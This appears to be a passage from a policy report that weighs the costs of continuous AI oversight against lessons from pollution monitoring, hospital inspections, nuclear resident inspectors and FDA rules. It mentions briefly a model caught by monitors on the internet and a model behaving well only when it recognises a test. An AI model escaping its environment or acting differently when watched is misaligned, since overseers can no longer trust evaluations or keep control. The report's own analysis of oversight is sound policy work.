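The American testing centre's $10 million a year is a small part of the budget of its parent agency, NIST. Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion for the 2026 financial year, including $55 million for AI research and measurement, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), which requests full funding for NIST's AI work.

In June 2026 a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would authorise $20 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2032. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called that level "insufficient" and offered an amendment proposing $100 million, then withdrew it. He acknowledged that nobody could yet say exactly how much money the centre needed or how many technical experts it should be able to hire. Even if the bill passes, Congress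 will still have to provide the money separately.

The British government plans to spend £240 million on its AI Security Institute over four years, or about £60 million a year, according to *Government to invest over £2 billion in the UK's AI ecosystem* (2025), a summary by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The British technology department, DSIT, states in its annual report that the institute has more than 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models.

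The institute took nearly two and a half years to test those models. If five developers each made an important change every month, retesting after every change would mean 60 evaluations a year, about five times the institute's average pace. Later tests of the same model could reuse earlier work, so the cost might not rise fivefold, but a government that wanted to repeat every test itself would need a larger staff. Computing would be a smaller problem, since 60 rounds of the leaderboard's tests at $36,000 each would cost about $2.2 million.

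OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the American centre more money and support, ABC News reports. Taxpayers would pay for this, although developers would get some of the benefit. Charging developers for each evaluation would shift the cost to them, but if evaluation is voluntary, the fee would also give them a reason to submit fewer models.

### Delay and legal duties

Continuous oversight can delay a product or stop ongoing research. OpenAI's pause after its monitors caught a model on the internet lasted 11 days. If, hypothetically, each day's delay to a new product cost a company $2 million in sales, an 11-day pause would cost $22 million, about 50 times as much as a year of monthly retesting. Some of those sales would only be delayed, but a competitor might take the rest. For a large developer, an hour of unnecessary delay could therefore cost more than another test.

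Checks on individual answers don't have to cause much delay. Sharma and colleagues designed their second classifier to check an answer word by word, so the user can start reading before the check is finished. If the classifier detects something harmful, it stops the answer partway. Human approval before each action would be much slower, especially for an agent that takes thousands of actions a day.

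Legal duties such as California's reports on internal use add staff time, and most of that cost depends on the number of models and reports, not the number of customers. For example, ten compliance staff at $300,000 each would cost $3 million a year. That would be 0.6 per cent of revenue for a developer with $500 million, the level at which California's fuller duties begin, and 0.006 per cent for one with $50 billion. The actual number of staff could be quite different, but a fixed duty takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue, which is a good reason for a revenue threshold.

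### Privacy

The classifier figures give a rough idea of how far monitoring intrudes on privacy at each stage. In Anthropic's final system, the probe checks every conversation and the larger classifier examines about one in 18. The system would refuse one query in 2,000. If people read every refused query, a service with 10 million queries a day would expose 5,000 of them to reviewers. At the original system's refusal rate of 0.38 per cent, reviewers would see 38,000. A lower false-alarm rate therefore protects privacy as well as saving labour.

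Better privacy can also make a monitor less accurate. Sharma and colleagues paid outside contractors for examples of harmless conversations instead of training on customers' conversations. They still needed 5,000 real conversations to measure how often the classifiers blocked harmless requests, because contractors may not ask the same things as customers. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that training data closer to real traffic could produce better classifiers. A developer could ask some customers for permission to use their conversations, but people with medical or commercial secrets would be least likely to agree, so the classifiers might make more mistakes on those subjects.

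## What have other fields learned from replacing periodic checks?

The cost of continuous AI oversight is easier to estimate than its benefit, because no company has used it for long. Regulators of air pollution and nuclear power have used both periodic and continuous checks for decades, and their records help show what changes when continuous checks replace periodic ones.

### Air monitors that ran one day in six

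The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits fine particles in outdoor air, and counties that exceed the limits face penalties. Many monitors catch the particles on a filter, which someone has to collect and send to a laboratory. To save money, the EPA lets many sites run their monitors only one day in six. It publishes each year's dates in advance because a random schedule would be harder to administer.

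*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite measurements to check the five unmonitored days in each six-day cycle. Near 1,193 sites between 2001 and 2013, particle pollution was 1.6 per cent higher on unmonitored days, about the same as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. Sites monitored every day had no such gap, and the gap closed at sites monitored one day in six after officials retired the monitor.

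The gap was much larger when a county risked breaking the rules. It exceeded 7 per cent if the previous month's average was above 15 micrograms per cubic metre, the annual limit at the time, but there was almost no gap if the air had recently been clean. Suppose a month's true average was 15.5 micrograms and ground-level pollution followed the satellite pattern. With a 7 per cent gap, the monitored days would average about 14.6, just under the limit. One such month wouldn't decide a county's status, because the official test used three years of readings.

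Local governments may have helped cause the gap. When they expect bad air, they can issue warnings that ask people to drive less and save energy. Zou found that these warnings were 10 per cent more likely to begin on a monitored day, though that accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings. Factories would have found it hard to coordinate on their own, since they don't usually see the previous month's readings.

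The timed check changed behaviour mainly on the days when it applied. After a monitor was retired, pollution rose on the formerly monitored days and changed little on the others. The daily sites show that people stop planning around the schedule when every day is monitored, but not that daily monitoring makes the air cleaner overall. A city that can persuade people to leave their cars at home on one bad day may not be able to do so all week.

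Daily monitoring cost about twice as much as monitoring one day in six, at roughly $41,000 per site a year compared with $21,000, according to EPA figures from 1993. Even monitoring every third day removed most of the gap, and the remaining difference of less than 0.3 per cent could easily be chance. Zou still found signs of gaming at some third-day sites with no daily monitor nearby.

A monitor that should be running can also be off on the day that matters. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tested whether American monitors tended to shut down when local governments had issued alerts about bad air. Among more than 1,300 monitors, it found suspicious clusters in 14 metropolitan areas. More frequent monitoring doesn't solve this, because the people who run the monitor have a reason to miss a reading.

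An AI developer that knows the date of a review could likewise postpone risky internal work until the reviewers leave. Random dates would make that harder, as would letting reviewers examine records from any day since their last visit. But Zou could find the gap only because a satellite was measuring the air independently, and there is no similar independent record of how a company uses its own models. Pollution is also easier to measure continuously, because the same instrument can detect the same particles for years, while a test written for one AI model may be nearly useless for the next.

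### When China automated its monitors

China's central government judged local officials partly on air quality, using pollution figures that those officials could influence. It then automated the monitors, on different dates in different cities. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) made 654 separate comparisons of reported pollution just before and just after automation. Reported levels of PM10, particles up to ten micrometres across, rose by 35 per cent immediately and stayed higher.

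Reported pollution rose by about a third because the measurements changed, not because the air suddenly became dirtier. If the automated readings were accurate, the old system had been reporting about 74 units of pollution for every 100 in the air. According to the American Economic Association, which publishes the study, the estimated change was positive in more than 70 per cent of cities and statistically significant in 33, so the false reporting was not confined to a few places. Greenstone and colleagues found in an earlier version of the study that underreporting was worse in poorer and more polluted cities.

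Automation mainly improved the record, but the better record led residents to search online more for face masks and air filters. Such searches predict purchases well. People had probably been buying too little protection because they thought the air was cleaner than it was.

Officials were still under pressure to report clean air. Private firms now operate monitoring stations for Chinese cities, and a 2026 paper, *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, examines what happens when a city also gives its monitoring firm other contracts. Air pollution dropped noticeably around the time the city and the firm signed such a contract. A reform affected these contracts in cities whose officials were young enough for promotion, but not in cities where they were 58 or older. The cities may have been buying favourable readings. If so, automation had moved part of the problem from the officials who reported the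 figures to the contractors who maintained the machines.

AI developers are in a similar position to the Chinese cities before automation, since they run the monitors, keep the logs and decide which incidents to report. Sending logs automatically to a regulator would make them harder to change afterwards, but it wouldn't reveal a model the company had never connected to the system.

The Chinese jump also shows how the first figures from any new AI monitoring rule could be misread. If reported incidents rise by a third in the month the rule takes effect, the most likely explanation is that companies have started counting properly. A regulator that treated the rise as a failure would give companies a reason to count less carefully.

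### Hospitals during inspection week

Most continuous safeguards rest partly on the hope that people take more care when watched. American hospitals offer an unusually direct test of this. Inspectors from the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, arrive without warning every 18 to 36 months and watch how staff wash their hands, manage medicines and write notes. A hospital can lose its accreditation if the inspection goes badly.

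*Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared patients admitted during an inspection week with those admitted in the three weeks before and after. The study covered 1,984 hospitals and about 1.7 million admissions under Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older Americans. Of the patients admitted during inspections, 7.03 per cent died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 per cent of the others. The gap was 0.12 percentage points when adjusted for differences between the patients.

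That gap would mean about 290 fewer deaths among the 244,787 patients admitted in inspection weeks, though the plausible range is about 25 to 540. To test whether the result was due to chance, Barnett and colleagues randomly shuffled the inspection dates 1,000 times. Only about five shuffles produced a drop as large as the real one. In major teaching hospitals, the adjusted gap was three times as large, at 0.38 percentage points.

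Barnett and colleagues think the improvement came from staff being more alert. It didn't appear to come from the things inspectors were checking. For example, Miller reports in *Under Scrutiny*, Harvard Medical School's account of the study, that rates of hospital-acquired infection did not change. A scorecard based on infection control would therefore have missed the main benefit of the visit.

The effect faded soon after the inspectors left. A hospital is under inspection for about one week every year and a half to three years, so almost all patients arrive when no inspectors are there. The study can't show that permanent inspection would save many more lives. Jena called a visit "an enormous fire drill for hospitals", and staff who are on alert every day may get used to it or burn out. The study also didn't measure what the visits cost, so we can't estimate from it what a longer period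 of vigilance would cost.

The evidence applies better to the people at AI companies than to the models. Staff may review alerts more carefully while outside evaluators are in the building. Constant monitoring might lose its effect on nurses as they tire of being watched, but that need not happen with software. However, a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test, much as hospital staff did better only during inspection week.

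### Inspectors who live near the reactor

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects American nuclear plants. In the 1970s its inspectors worked from five regional offices and spent only about a quarter of their time at the plants, so they had to rely heavily on the owners' records. After a two-year trial in which two inspectors lived near four plants, a 1977 NRC staff paper compared five arrangements, with projected costs for 1981.

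| Arrangement | Inspection staff | Yearly cost | Hours on site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits from regional offices | 925 | $43.1 million | 175,000 |
| Inspectors living near groups of plants | 1,098 | $51.3 million | 220,000 |
| Full-time inspectors at every plant | 1,147 | $55.4 million | 375,000 |
| Inspectors at operating plants day and night | 1,410 | $66.9 million | 825,000 |
| Inspectors in control rooms day and night as well | 1,784 | $80.5 million | 1,320,000 |

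Replacing the visits with full-time inspectors would have cost about $62 for each extra hour on site. Extending this to day-and-night cover at operating plants would have cost only about $26 for each extra hour. The NRC's staff still recommended full-time inspectors over day-and-night cover, because the night hours would be much less useful. Little of importance happens in a plant at night, and the staff doubted that they could keep a highly qualified inspector usefully occupied. Full-time inspectors would spend eight times as long as visiting inspectors on direct observation and measurement, and night cover would add only modestly to that.

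The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) placed its first 20 resident inspectors at nuclear plants in 1978. The accident at Three Mile Island the following March sped up the programme, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*, and by 1981 every operating plant had a resident inspector. NRC figures from 2022 put the total at about 150, with at least two at each plant. Residents read the operators' logs, watch repairs and tests, and can walk into the control room without an escort.

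Resident inspectors are now expensive. The NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) sets a rate of $337 an hour, including the agency's overheads, and assumes that an employee spends 1,481 hours a year on direct work. That comes to about $500,000 a year per inspector, or $1 million for a plant with two. The actual bill is probably higher, because the NRC charges the plant for all the time a resident is on duty, according to the rules on the eCFR website. Since the plant's owner pays, a tight federal budget is less of an obstacle to keeping residents than if taxpayers paid.

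The benefits of this spending are hard to measure. GAO's *Placing Resident Inspectors At Nuclear Powerplant Sites* (1979), a report by Congress's auditors, supported the programme but found that the NRC had no definitive way to measure how effective its inspections were. Residents clearly know more about a plant than visiting inspectors did, and they can respond faster to an accident. It is harder to prove that operators run a plant more safely because a resident is there, since the NRC put residents at every plant within a few years and left none for comparison.

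### Growing close to the plant

GAO also worried that a resident inspector who knew most of the staff by their first names might come to feel part of the plant, and even defend it against outsiders. The NRC's code of conduct therefore extended to inspectors' private lives. They had to be careful about which clubs their wives joined and who their children's best friends were, often in small towns where they had most in common with the plant's employees.

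The other precaution was to limit how long an inspector could stay at one site, but the NRC has changed the limit several times. The NRC's *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity* (1997) describes the changes. The limit began at three years and rose to five in 1981. The agency dropped it in 1984, after GAO warned that forced moves would make experienced inspectors leave, and restored the five-year limit in 1988. The limit is now seven years.

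However, a resident inspector needs one to two years to get to know a plant. In November 1997, residents other than the senior ones had been at their current site for an average of 1.36 years, so many were probably still learning. Turnover had doubled in three years, with 22 per cent of inspectors leaving the programme in 1997. The NRC thought the five-year limit had helped to keep inspectors objective, but it gave no measurement of objectivity to compare with the lost experience.

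The programme's best-known failure was caused at least as much by missing expertise as by friendship. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a pineapple in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Acid in leaking cooling water had been eating away the metal for at least four years. In its 2004 investigation, GAO found that the resident inspectors had known about all the signs of a leak. The plant had seldom needed to clean its air coolers before, but it had cleaned them 28 times in under three years, and acid had clogged its radiation monitors hundreds of times.

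The resident inspectors didn't realise what the signs meant and assumed that the company understood the problem and would fix it. The leak had risen from about 0.06 gallons a minute to between 0.15 and 0.25, but this didn't prompt a closer look because it was still below the NRC's fixed limit of one gallon a minute. Specialists who might have recognised the danger never heard about it. The shutdown and repairs cost the owner about $640 million.

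Having someone there every day improved the record of what was happening, but nobody acted on that record. An AI company could make the same mistake with a monitor that raises an alert only above a fixed score. If a model's rate of unauthorised actions triples but stays below the threshold, somebody still needs to ask why.

### Would resident inspectors suit AI companies?

At the NRC's rate, two inspectors at each of the roughly five leading American AI developers would cost about $5 million a year, half the budget of the government's AI testing centre. People with the right skills would probably demand higher salaries than nuclear inspectors, but a large developer could still easily afford two.

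The speed of AI development is a bigger obstacle. The hole at Davis-Besse took years to form, and an inspector can spend two years learning how a reactor works because the reactor will still be there afterwards. Anthropic introduced a successor to Mythos Preview 105 days after its staff began using Mythos Preview. A resident inspector at an AI company would do better to learn things that outlast a single model, such as how the company approves internal use, what its monitors cover and who has the power to stop a model.

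The NRC's reason for not paying for night cover doesn't apply to AI companies either, because AI agents can work at full speed at three in the morning, when a nuclear plant is quiet. GAO estimated that round-the-clock cover would take five or six inspectors per plant, and an AI company would need as many. It would make more sense to use software to monitor the agents overnight and have the resident inspector check whether the software worked.

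Nuclear regulators are also reducing their own inspections. In March 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) voted for changes that, together with others already made or proposed, will cut routine inspection hours by 38 per cent, according to its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. Under the staff's plan, a typical site will go from about 2,000 hours a year to 1,245 (*NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls*, Nuclear News, 2026). Both resident inspectors will stay and take over some work from regional teams.

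The case for cutting inspections is that plants have become safer. The NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) reports that events that could have led to a serious accident have fallen by about 60 per cent since 2000, and that emergency shutdowns have roughly halved. But inspections may be part of the reason. An NRC employee told CNN that inspectors had found significant safety problems that the plants had missed. Still, twenty-five years of steady data on a familiar type of reactor is a much better basis for relaxing oversight than any AI developer can offer. The NRC has not decided whether new types of reactor will need resident inspectors.

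### Medical software with changes approved in advance

Medicine has a safeguard for products that keep changing. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally has to review a significant change to a medical device before the manufacturer can sell the new version. That is awkward for AI software, which a company may want to retrain every few months. Since the law changed in December 2022, the manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. FDA guidance for AI-enabled devices, finalised two years later, asks the manufacturer to list the changes it expects to make, assess their risks and explain how it will test each one.

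Suppose a company sells software that detects signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners, provided that each update detects at least 95 per cent of the strokes in a fixed set of test scans. To make the software detect tumours as well, the company would have to apply again.

This deals well with the problem of who decides whether a change is significant. The company proposes the boundary, but the FDA has to accept it before the first sale, whereas California lets AI developers write their own definition. The fixed test also keeps small declines from adding up unnoticed. It helps less when the software stays the same but the patients change, for instance because a hospital starts treating a younger population. Somebody has to monitor the software's results in use to notice that.

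These plans are too new for anyone to know whether they make devices safer. They suit a device with one job much better than a general AI model. The makers of stroke software can define a correct answer and list most of the ways they might improve the software. A developer that gives a general model better tools may not know what new abilities will result, so it can't describe them in a plan. The method could still work for particular uses of a general model, or for planned changes to its safeguards.

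### Drug trials that finish late

When an important check comes after release, it can run years late, as the FDA has found with drugs. Under accelerated approval, the agency can allow a drug for a serious disease on early evidence, such as shrinking tumours, if the company agrees to confirm later that patients benefit. The inspector general of the US health department reported in 2022 that, of 278 approvals granted this way, 104 had unfinished confirmatory trials. In 35 of those cases, at least one trial had passed its original completion date, and a few were more than five years late.

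Some delays have innocent causes. Patients are less willing to join a trial in which they might get a placebo once their own doctor can prescribe the drug. But a company already selling a drug also has little reason to hurry a trial that could end its sales. In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth. A larger trial showed in 2019 that Makena didn't work, but it stayed on the market until 2023.

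Requiring a confirmatory trial after release had therefore moved the problem, because patients took the drug for years without anyone knowing whether it worked. The 2022 law tried to correct this by letting the FDA require the trial to be under way before approval, and by making it faster to withdraw approval.

Delay would do more damage to AI oversight than to drug oversight. The results of a late drug trial still apply to what patients are taking, because the drug's formula hasn't changed, but an AI evaluation that arrives a year late may describe a version that nobody uses any more. Lawmakers who want AI developers to keep checking their models after release could borrow the idea behind the 2022 law and require monitoring to be staffed and running before release.
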